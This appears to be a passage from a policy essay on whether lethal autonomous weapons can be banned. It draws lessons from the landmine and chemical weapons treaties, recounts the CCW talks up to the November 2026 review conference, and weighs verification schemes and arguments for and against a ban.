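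The effect on casualties is harder to judge. By the campaign's count, mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured roughly 9,000 people in 1999 and about 3,500 in 2013, but the number rose again with the wars in Syria, Yemen and elsewhere. Common Dreams reports 165,724 recorded casualties from 1999 to 2024, or about 6,400 a year. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 for 2025, the highest annual figure since 2020. Deaths hardly changed (1,945 in 2024 and 1,955 in 2025), but injuries rose by 14% to 4,930, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026).

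These totals are a poor measure of whether members comply with the treaty, because they include casualties from unexploded shells and casualties in countries outside the treaty. Two such countries, Myanmar and Syria, accounted for half of the 2025 casualties, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Many of the Syrian victims were people returning home after the government of Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024.

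A ban also cannot undo earlier use. *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), from the British demining charity MAG, reports that deminers cleared 163 square kilometres in 2025. Ukraine suspects contamination across about 132,000 square kilometres. Clearing an area that size at the 2025 pace would take about 800 years, although surveys usually find that most suspected land is safe.

### Armed groups that gave up mines

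Only states can join the mine ban treaty, so Geneva Call, a Swiss organisation founded in 2000, offers armed groups a written pledge to stop using, making and storing anti-personnel mines and to let monitors check compliance. More than 50 groups have signed it. The Polisario Front, which wants independence for Western Sahara, signed in 2005 and had destroyed more than 20,000 mines by early 2019.

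Most signatories appear to have complied, but Geneva Call depends heavily on their own reports and on access to the places where they fight. The Philippine army accused one of the first signatories, the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, of laying mines, and a fact-finding mission in 2009 could not establish whether the accusation was true. Government accusations can also be wrong. In May 2009 a mine killed seven Turkish soldiers near the town of Çukurca. The army blamed the Kurdish militants of the PKK, who had signed the pledge in 2006, but later evidence indicated that Turkish troops had laid the mine, although Turkey was a member of the mine ban treaty at the time.

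The groups that sign are probably not typical. A group that hopes to govern a territory one day gains recognition by signing, and a group that rarely used mines gives up little. ABC News lists new mine use by armed groups in 12 countries, including Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, where insurgents have also started using drones. Wallach's second premise still holds, since nobody can make an armed group accept limits. But his opponents can reply that dozens of groups accepted them without a state to represent them or a court to punish them.

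### Five members leave

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the mine ban treaty since late 2025. Poland was the last, on 20 February 2026. All five are next to or near Russia and cited regional security as their reason. Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's yearly report, had counted 166 members before they left. Lebanon has since joined, so there are now 162.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a member that gives notice during a war remains bound until the war ends. Instead, in 2025, it told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty, a step Landmine Monitor considers unlawful. Landmine Monitor has also found that Ukraine has used anti-personnel mines. In November 2024, the United States had agreed to supply some, although Ukraine was still a full member.

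Ukraine's foreign ministry argues that Russia's mass use of mines has created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". This is close to premise 4 of Wallach's argument, that states adopt a weapon because a rival has it. Russia never joined the treaty and so did not violate it, but its use of mines still led some of its neighbours to withdraw their own commitments.

Only five members, or 3%, left the treaty, which is far from a collapse. But those five are among the members with the most reason to expect a land invasion. Many of the others have never had to choose between keeping the treaty and defending a long border against a much larger army, so their continued membership is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems.

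### Chemical weapons: a stronger ban, with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has 193 members, including the United States, Russia and China. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Eight members declared stockpiles totalling about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. In July 2023 workers in Kentucky destroyed the last declared munition, a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin.

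That total covers only what governments admitted to having. In August 2013 Assad's forces attacked suburbs of Damascus with sarin, killing at least several hundred people and, by an American estimate, more than 1,400. The United States threatened air strikes, and Syria joined the convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but it kept some. Its air force used sarin again in April 2017 and dropped chlorine on several towns. In 2021 the convention's other members suspended Syria's voting rights.

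Inspectors could search much more freely after Assad fell. In August 2026 they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs from stocks that his government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reports that Syria had regained its vote in the OPCW in July. In November the new government announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile, according to Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (2026).

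One of the world's strictest inspection systems failed for more than a decade to account for bombs that a member state was hiding. Software that lets a drone choose its own targets would be even harder to find, because it takes up no space in a warehouse and its owner can delete it before an inspector arrives.

Chlorine is perhaps a closer parallel to civilian AI. Cities need it to clean their drinking water, so nobody could ban the substance itself. The convention instead prohibits any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, so putting chlorine in a bomb is illegal. A treaty could apply a similar rule to target-recognition software. Governments could then condemn the software's use in banned weapons, but the rule would not make it harder to get, just as the convention did not make chlorine harder to get in Syria.

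### Aum Shinrikyo

On 20 March 1995, five members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, carried bags of liquid sarin onto Tokyo subway trains and pierced them with sharpened umbrella tips. The attack killed 14 people, one of whom died of her injuries 25 years later, and harmed thousands. The cult had already used sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994, in an attack that killed eight people.

These attacks show that a private group can make a weapon that governments have agreed to give up. Japan had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention but did not ratify it until later in 1995, so the attacks are not a fair test of the convention. A treaty between states would not have bound the cult anyway.

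Aum's attacks also suggest how difficult it was to make and use sarin. The group had thousands of followers, trained chemists and enough money to build a sarin factory, but the factory never worked at the planned scale. For the Tokyo attack, Aum hurriedly made an impure batch and used a crude method to spread the liquid. No terrorist group has carried out a deadlier nerve agent attack in the three decades since.

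This difficulty probably protected people more than the ban did. Even with good instructions, every new group that wants sarin has to find the ingredients and repeat dangerous chemistry. But once one team has written software that finds targets reliably, others can copy it at almost no cost. They would still have to fit it to their own drones and test it, but they could skip much of the kind of work that Aum failed at.

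### Did violations by Iraq and Syria spread?

Wallach claims that Iraq's and Syria's violations of earlier bans did not spread to other states. The claim about Iraq is doubtful for chemical weapons. Iraq attacked Iranian troops with mustard gas and nerve agents in the 1980s, in breach of a 1925 treaty, and Iran responded by starting its own chemical weapons programme. Iran later acknowledged this to the OPCW and said it had ended the programme after the 1988 ceasefire. Fear of falling behind an enemy was therefore enough to make Iran imitate Iraq, at least for a few years.

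The Syrian half is stronger. No state is known to have acquired chemical weapons because Syria used them. The United States has accused Russia of using a choking agent in Ukraine, which Russia denies, and Sudan's army of using chemical weapons in the country's civil war. Sudan's delegation told the convention's members in November 2026 that a national committee had begun to check the allegations, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Participates in 31st Conference of States Parties to Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026). Even if both accusations are true, neither government needed Syria's example to use such weapons, though both could have seen that Assad stayed in power for eleven years after the Damascus attack.

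Wallach's claim also covers only states. The armed group Islamic State made mustard gas and used it in Iraq and Syria in 2015 and 2016. It held territory in both countries, each of which had a history of chemical weapons use by its government, and it may have drawn on people who had worked on Iraq's old programme.

In *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Wallach adds that a ban has power even when nobody can fully enforce it, because violators face condemnation and sometimes worse. He points out that Iraq's chemical and biological weapons helped justify the invasion of 2003. The example is awkward because Iraq's worst chemical attacks had taken place some fifteen years earlier, when many governments said little, and the invading forces found no active weapons programme. Punishment that comes so late and rests on false intelligence is a poor deterrent.

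The contrast with mines matters more for autonomous weapons. Russia's use of mines helped persuade five states to take back a weapon they had renounced, while Syria's use of gas apparently persuaded none. Much of this difference is probably due to military usefulness. Masks and suits protect trained soldiers from gas fairly well, and a modern army usually has better ways to attack them. A minefield still slows almost any army crossing it. If autonomous drones keep working where jamming defeats piloted ones, a state that gives them up will feel the loss, as Poland and Finland expected to with mines.

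### Crootof's eight traits

In *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015), the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof made this kind of comparison more systematically. She reviewed attempts to ban nine weapons and methods of war, from crossbows to blinding lasers, and identified eight traits that seem to make a ban more likely to succeed, only one of which autonomous weapons clearly had.

| Trait | Did autonomous weapons have it in 2015? |
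|---|---|
| The weapon causes unnecessary suffering | No, a robot's bullet wounds in the same way as a soldier's |
| It is inherently indiscriminate | No, militaries already used some autonomous weapons lawfully |
| It is ineffective | No, some react faster than people can |
| Other weapons can do the same job | Often not |
| The ban is clear and narrow | Difficult, because nobody agreed on a definition and violations would be hard to see |
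| Earlier rules exist to build on | None that were directly relevant |
| The public is concerned and campaigners are active | Yes, there was a strong campaign, though little protest about the weapons already in service |
| Enough states are committed | No, only a few wanted a ban |

Crootof doesn't say how much each trait should count, so nobody can add them up into a probability. But most failed bans tried to prohibit extremely effective weapons that had no substitute at the time. States were fairly willing to stop dropping bombs from balloons, for instance, until the aeroplane made bombing from the air much more useful.

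A useful weapon can still be banned successfully, though. Crootof notes that the ban on chemical weapons was among the most successful even though the weapons had proved effective in many situations. A ban can also help create the conditions that sustain it. The mine ban treaty increased the stigma against mines, and each new member can make it easier for the next to join. State support for a ban on autonomous weapons grew at first, from about five countries in 2014 to 19 by the end of 2016, but none of the leading military powers was pushing for one.

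Some of the answers look different after the war in Ukraine. The drones in the reported Bakhmut test, which attacked whatever their software recognised in a section of the front, come much closer to being indiscriminate than a ship's gun that shoots at missiles. Substitutes for autonomous drones have also improved. Piloted drones with last-second guidance or fibre-optic cables can do much of the same work, so a ban on drones that choose their own targets might weaken an army less than Crootof's analysis implies. A ban would weaken it more in air defence, where attacks can arrive faster than people can approve each shot.

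### Where to draw the line

A narrow ban on robotic weapons could exempt air defence. Crootof expects states to accept narrow bans more readily, but warns that exemptions would let militaries keep investing in autonomy, which is much of what campaigners want to prevent. The campaign against landmines chose a complete ban, which produced a simple rule and a strong stigma, though the United States might have joined if the other countries had allowed certain exceptions.

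Wallach wants to start with a broad moral principle that machines should not make life-and-death decisions about people. He would then allow exceptions, such as defences against incoming missiles. A state seeking an exception would have to show that it can control the weapon and answer for its use. This approach might build public support, but governments would argue over what the principle prohibits. That is a problem because, according to Crootof's history, vague bans have usually worked poorly.

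The mine ban treaty offers a precedent for drawing the line at human control. It bans mines that a victim sets off, but not those that a soldier fires by remote control. The American Claymore, a small mine that sprays steel balls in one direction, can work either way. A member may keep Claymores that a soldier triggers while watching the target, but may not attach a tripwire, even though the conversion takes only minutes. Members have accepted this distinction for more than 25 years.

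The Claymore rule would be harder to enforce for drones. A deminer can find and photograph a tripwire, but Wallach accepts that the use of autonomy, which states are likely to disguise, is much harder to prove after the fact than the use of mines. The rule also works partly because an army gains little by cheating with a single Claymore, whereas it could gain a great deal by secretly enabling autonomous attacks across its whole drone fleet.

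Autonomy would be easier to restore than a stock of landmines, as well as easier to hide. Finland destroyed more than a million mines after it joined the treaty, and now that it has left, it must make or buy new ones, which takes time and gives its neighbours some warning. An air force that deleted its target-selection software could reinstall it overnight. Rivals have less reason to relax when a state can reverse its promise so quickly, even if it means to keep it.

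Mines and chemical weapons therefore show that a weapon can sometimes be controlled even after many states and armed groups have it. They give less reason to expect states to restrain all autonomy in weapons, because autonomy is useful, cheap to copy and hard to detect. A ban on autonomous weapons that hunt people has better prospects because it would still allow missile defences, it would build on the existing rule against victim-activated mines, and armies could often use remotely piloted drones instead.

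## Treaty talks and voluntary declarations up to November 2026

Common rules might bind states that another military's promises do not. Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2013, and by November 2026 most of those taking part wanted to start negotiating a treaty. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one government can block the others, as Russia did.

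### Thirteen years of talks

At first the parties agreed only "to discuss the questions" that the technology raised. They held informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and then set up a formal expert group open to every party, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group cannot make law; it reports to the parties, who then set its next mandate.

In 2019 the parties adopted eleven guiding principles. Germany described them as "politically binding regulation", while campaigners complained that the talks were moving "at a snail's pace" (Sauer, 2021, *Stepping back from the brink*). In 2021 several delegations, especially India and Cuba, objected to most of a draft report. The chair could publish it only as a summary in his own name, so that year's review conference had little to build on, according to SIPRI.

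The 2021 conference told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 the parties went a little further and gave the group the task to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", meaning parts of some written agreement, "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* calls this "a carefully crafted formula". It let governments that wanted a treaty work on the same text as governments that did not.

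The result was the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that the Dutch chair revised from session to session. Members accepted its wording only provisionally, on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Even the opening words of the first paragraph were still in square brackets, which diplomats use for disputed text.

Support for negotiating on this basis grew quickly. Brazil spoke for 42 supporting countries in September 2025, and a year later there were more than 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). But diplomats doubted that the talks would succeed, because the United States and Russia were opposed, according to Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026). The group adopted its final report by consensus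 on 4 September 2026, after the two countries had weakened the text.

The UN General Assembly was more favourable. In 2025, 156 states backed a resolution urging the CCW parties to complete the draft "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), the coalition that campaigns for a treaty. In October 2026, 163 countries voted for another resolution on the subject. These votes show which way most governments lean, but such resolutions are not binding, so governments can vote for them without taking on any obligation.

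### What the majority proposed

The CCW has five protocols, each a binding agreement on a particular kind of weapon. Early in October 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, ending with the expert group submitting a draft of a new protocol. On 22 October a coalition of 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict negotiating mandate. Britain did not back the statement, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Guardian.

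A day later Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). This added only five days in total but gave reluctant governments another year.

### The review conference

The conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November. The day before, Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) reported that diplomats expected Russia to object to the usual practice of letting observers, including the European Union, speak. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia did hold up the talks on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights.

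Russia had done something similar in November 2024, when it would not confirm the rules of procedure without limits on observers, so the parties had to hold their annual meeting informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The next year's annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament organisation.

Once the delegates began discussing substance, a clear majority supported Schialer's plan. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The states counted as open to negotiations probably include some that would not have pressed for them.

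The most detailed account of what followed is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). His newsletter belongs to Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and parts of his account rely on what delegates said in the corridors. By Thursday evening, he writes, square brackets surrounded every operative part of the proposal. The majority then gave way step by step:

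| Time | Proposed task for the expert group |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain |
| Friday night | Work on "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
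| 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

At 2 a.m. the text no longer committed anyone to a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". There were rumours among delegates that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow allowing him to accept any negotiations. The talks ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

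Under the new mandate, the expert group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028. It will then recommend whether the parties should adopt a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, Jurist reports. Russia and the United States can each veto the text and, later, the decision on its legal status.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that the parties had not agreed to negotiate binding rules. The UN's head of disarmament, Izumi Nakamitsu, said people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026.

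The official mandates partly support Thöni. The current mandate uses the same verb as the 2021 one, "elaborate", but what the group has to produce has changed from "possible measures" in 2021 to "elements of an instrument" in 2023 and now to an instrument. That change took the parties five years, during which Russia deployed the V2U and the antenna-less Molniya.

### Why Russia and the United States objected

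Both governments say that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. That law bans deliberate attacks on civilians, whether a soldier or a computer picks the target. The United States prefers voluntary norms and would largely leave each state to impose its own controls.

Russia also says that any talks must weigh humanitarian concerns against military needs. In a 2025 statement it called the expert group "the best forum" for discussing military AI because the group could keep a "reasonable balance" between the two. It has opposed taking up the issue in the General Assembly. Russia voted against one such resolution because, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), the resolution pursued an "unacceptable goal". The expert group is the one forum where Russia has a veto, which it has used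 to prevent negotiations.

The case for relying on existing law is stronger than campaigners sometimes admit, because humanitarian law binds armed groups as well as states in a civil war, and a new treaty between governments might not. But humanitarian law was written for commanders who decide what to attack. It prohibits indiscriminate weapons without specifying how well a user must be able to predict what software will select, or how long a drone may search on its own. The expert group had been drafting answers to those questions. If existing law already answered them, a protocol restating the answers should have placed few new limits on Russia or the United States.

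Russia and the United States may not deserve equal blame for the outcome. In Løvold's account of the last hours, only Russia rejects particular words, though his headline names both governments and he describes both as weakening the text. The United States might have blocked "negotiate" if Russia had accepted it, but Russia never did, so the American delegation did not have to decide whether to block the word.

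In *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, written after the 2016 talks, Wallach noted that the United States and other large military powers said in public that they would support a ban if the member states wanted one, but made clear in private that they did not want it. He thought the campaigners had some leverage because the CCW had already failed to ban landmines in the 1990s, and a second failure on a popular cause might damage the whole convention. Pakistan made almost the same appeal in November 2026, telling delegates that the decision would make or break the convention's credibility. The appeal did not persuade Russia, which may not mind if the convention loses credibility.

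### Ways around the veto

Even within the CCW, states may be able to start negotiations without consensus. Stop Killer Robots (2026) points to Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of the parties can call a conference to negotiate a new protocol. The convention has 128 parties, so a majority is 65. By August 2026, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft.

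The 66 states are just enough for a majority on paper, but some that are ready to negotiate alongside Russia and the United States might not vote to go ahead over their objections. If two of the 66 changed their minds, there would be no majority. The states at such a conference might also decide to work by consensus, which would again let any one of them block a decision.

The other possibility is to move the talks out of the CCW, as the supporters of the mine ban did. The negotiators could then write strict rules, but the countries that rely most on autonomous weapons would probably not join. If the talks stay in the CCW, any text that Russia and the United States accept is likely to be weak. The effect of a treaty without the major powers would depend largely on how those powers responded to it.

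### Voluntary declarations

Some governments have tried to agree on principles without a treaty. The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023, with delegates from more than 60 countries. According to Wallach, it organised the summit after eight years of talks had failed to produce binding rules. More than 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a short "call to action" on using military AI responsibly. Russia did not take part.

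At the summit the US State Department released a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. By late 2024 nearly 60 states had endorsed it, most of them American allies or partners. China and Russia had not. The endorsing governments promise, among other things, to:

- review the legality of military AI systems
- have senior officials oversee the most consequential ones
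- test systems for clearly defined uses
- train the people who operate them
- keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly

Much of this resembles Directive 3000.09, so the declaration is an attempt to persuade other militaries to give the same assurances as the Pentagon. That is a sensible response to Wallach's second premise, because when many parties own these weapons, most of the risk comes from the other owners. But no one checks whether governments keep the promises they make, and governments can abandon them without penalty. The declaration prohibits no weapons. Its first version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the revised version of November 2023 left that out.

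The REAIM summits have since lost support. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action", which did call for human control over nuclear weapons, but China declined to endorse it. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

Voluntary principles can still help a willing military write better rules. Officials in a small country without its own test procedures may be glad to copy another country's. But the governments most likely to sign are those that already intended to be careful. Armed groups have not signed, and neither the declaration nor the REAIM documents bind them or prevent a state that signs from supplying them.

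### Verifying a few lines of code

A treaty would be more useful to its members if they could tell when someone was breaking it. Older arms control agreements limited things that inspectors could count or measure. The treaty on conventional forces in Europe, for example, relied on precise definitions of tanks and other equipment. Negotiators could also limit a missile's range or where a country stationed it.

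Sauer explains why this does not work for autonomy. An inspector cannot tell from the outside how much a weapon depends on human input, and the software that chooses its targets could be running on a distant computer. Sauer therefore thinks it was a mistake to look for a definition that would separate autonomous weapons from all others. He wants states to accept a duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, whatever equipment they use.

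This makes the rule easier to write, but inspectors would then have to verify what people did during an attack. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who work on arms control, proposed a method in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). Each time an operator approved an attack, the system would record what the operator saw, what order they gave and when. A computer would turn the record into a short code, called a cryptographic hash, which would no longer match the record if anyone changed even one character. The military would send the code to an international body and keep the record secret. If another state later alleged that an attack was autonomous, the military could show inspectors the record of that attack, and they could check that it still matched the code.

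The method would require sending little data. A common type of code takes up 32 bytes, so an army that made 10,000 attacks a day would send about 320 kilobytes daily, less than a typical photograph. Checking a random sample could also reveal false records without the need to open every record. If 1% of the records were false, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one false record.

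But inspectors would have to recognise that the record was false. The code proves only that nobody has changed a record since the military submitted it, and the record could have been false already. Software could generate an approval for each target it chose, with a plausible time and an officer's name. Even a genuine approval may mean little if the officer accepted a hundred suggestions in a few minutes. If nobody recorded an attack, there would be no code to check.

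Missing records could still be incriminating if investigators knew whose weapon had been used. In Zaporizhzhia the wreckage was clearly Russian, so if Russia had belonged to such a treaty, it would have had to produce a record or explain why it had none. In Libya, several countries supplied weapons and nobody could establish which weapon had hit whom, so inspectors would not have known which country to ask.

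Engineers could go further and build a lock that kept a weapon from detonating until it received a fresh approval code from an operator. This would help with verification and prevent some accidents. But jamming could block the code, and the military that owned the weapon could probably remove the lock. Commanders would be most tempted to remove it in the conditions that make autonomy useful. They would also hesitate to show their sensor recordings to inspectors, since an enemy could use the recordings to learn how to hide.

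These measures are therefore more useful to a state that wants to prove it is complying than to one trying to detect another's violations. Two rivals that both preferred to keep people in control might use them to reassure each other. In 2023 Wallach wrote that there was "little confidence" in a ban because compliance was so hard to verify, but he still urged governments to limit the weapons.

### Anderson and Waxman's case for gradual norms

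Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, oppose a ban. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), they argue that it would bind only the states that obey it, which are not the most worrying ones. They would rather have the United States and its allies develop standards for designing, reviewing and using the weapons, explain these openly, and let them gradually become international norms.

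Their premise that a ban restrains only those who accept it is true, but it does not favour gradual norms, which have the same limit and are easier to abandon. The American approach since 2012 has been close to what they recommended, but a government that is supposed to lead by example can change course after an election. In 2026 the White House ordered a rewrite of the directive within 90 days, and the United States did not endorse the final document at A Coruña.

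The argument becomes stronger if a ban would put the states that obey it at a disadvantage. If one army gives up autonomous drones and its enemy secretly keeps them, the ban may help the enemy. The disadvantage may be tolerable where piloted drones can do the same job, but probably not in missile defence, which Wallach would exempt from a ban.

Anderson and Waxman also point out that engineers automate one function after another, so autonomy arrives in small steps with no obvious place to draw a line. Wallach agrees, but concludes that governments should set a limit before they pass it. The lack of a clear boundary supports both views, because it makes a ban harder to write but also makes it more likely that gradual norms will follow whatever militaries have already built.

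The remaining argument from opponents of a ban is that machines might one day spare civilians better than soldiers do, so a ban would lead to more deaths. This is a good reason to let the parties revise a ban, or to permit weapons that meet a high standard of proof that they spare civilians, but a weaker reason to have no ban now. The drones reported so far have been cheap weapons with simple recognition software, and nobody has shown that they protect civilians better than a pilot would.

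### Wallach's ten points

Wallach's plan, from *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, tries to avoid a long argument over definitions. In brief, he would have supporters of a ban:

1. Establish the principle that machines should not make life-and-death decisions about people.
2. Require a person's approval at the time of the attack, since an advance order or a human on the loop is not enough.
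3. Ask national leaders to declare that autonomous weapons violate existing humanitarian law.
4. Examine borderline cases to decide when a weapon merely carries out a commander's intention.
5. Stress that some weapons will act unpredictably and that most are hard to test.
6. Publicise the cases that nearly everyone would ban, such as autonomous weapons able to launch nuclear warheads.
7. Accept necessary exceptions, including existing missile defences.
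8. Allow for later ones, perhaps for weapons that protect refugees or attack only uncrewed submarines.
9. Use the least acceptable weapons to win support for a broad ban with a procedure for adding exceptions.
10. Make anyone who wants an exception prove that the weapon is controllable and answer for its use.

The last point is the most useful because under Wallach's plan a state that wanted an autonomous weapon would have to make the case for it, whereas in the CCW the states that want limits have to persuade everyone else. But Wallach does not say in the ten points who would judge that case. If the members judged by consensus, one state could block every exception, and if each state judged for itself, there could be so many exceptions that the ban would have little effect.

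The third point is less convincing now that Russia and the United States cite existing humanitarian law as a reason not to write new rules. If national leaders declared that this law already prohibited autonomous weapons, they might strengthen the stigma, but they would also make it easier to argue that a treaty was unnecessary.

Wallach's objection to the Pentagon's assurances, that they do not bind other states and armed groups, also applies in part to the treaty he proposes, which would not bind states that refuse to join. He concedes that some would break a ban, though he expects it to slow the arms race and stigmatise use anyway. That is a reasonable hope, but his point about the Pentagon cannot establish how other governments would behave.

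The invented example from the discussion of the 2012 directive can show what is at stake. One careful state had a 0.1% chance each year of a grave failure and twenty others had a 1% chance each, which made the chance of at least one failure 18.3%. Suppose fifteen of the twenty join a treaty and halve their risk, while five stay out:

| How the five holdouts respond | Chance of at least one grave failure in a year |
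|---|---|
| They carry on as before (1% each) | 11.9% |
| They expand their programmes and double their risk | 16.2% |
| They triple their risk | 20.4% |

Anderson and Waxman in effect fear the outcome in the bottom row, in which holdouts exploit other states' restraint and the world ends up worse off. Wallach expects an outcome closer to the top row, because other states did not copy Syria when it used chemical weapons. However, Iran did copy Iraq, and Russia's mines helped drive five states to leave the mine ban. For a weapon that armies find useful, the middle row may be the safest guess.

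A treaty could also reach some armed groups indirectly. Its members could make it a crime to build or sell the banned weapons, which would give their police a reason to act on a warning like the one Anthropic passed on about the missile builders in Yemen. A declaration of principles creates no such crime. But the police could act only within the member states, and a group with a sponsor outside the treaty could still rely on that sponsor.
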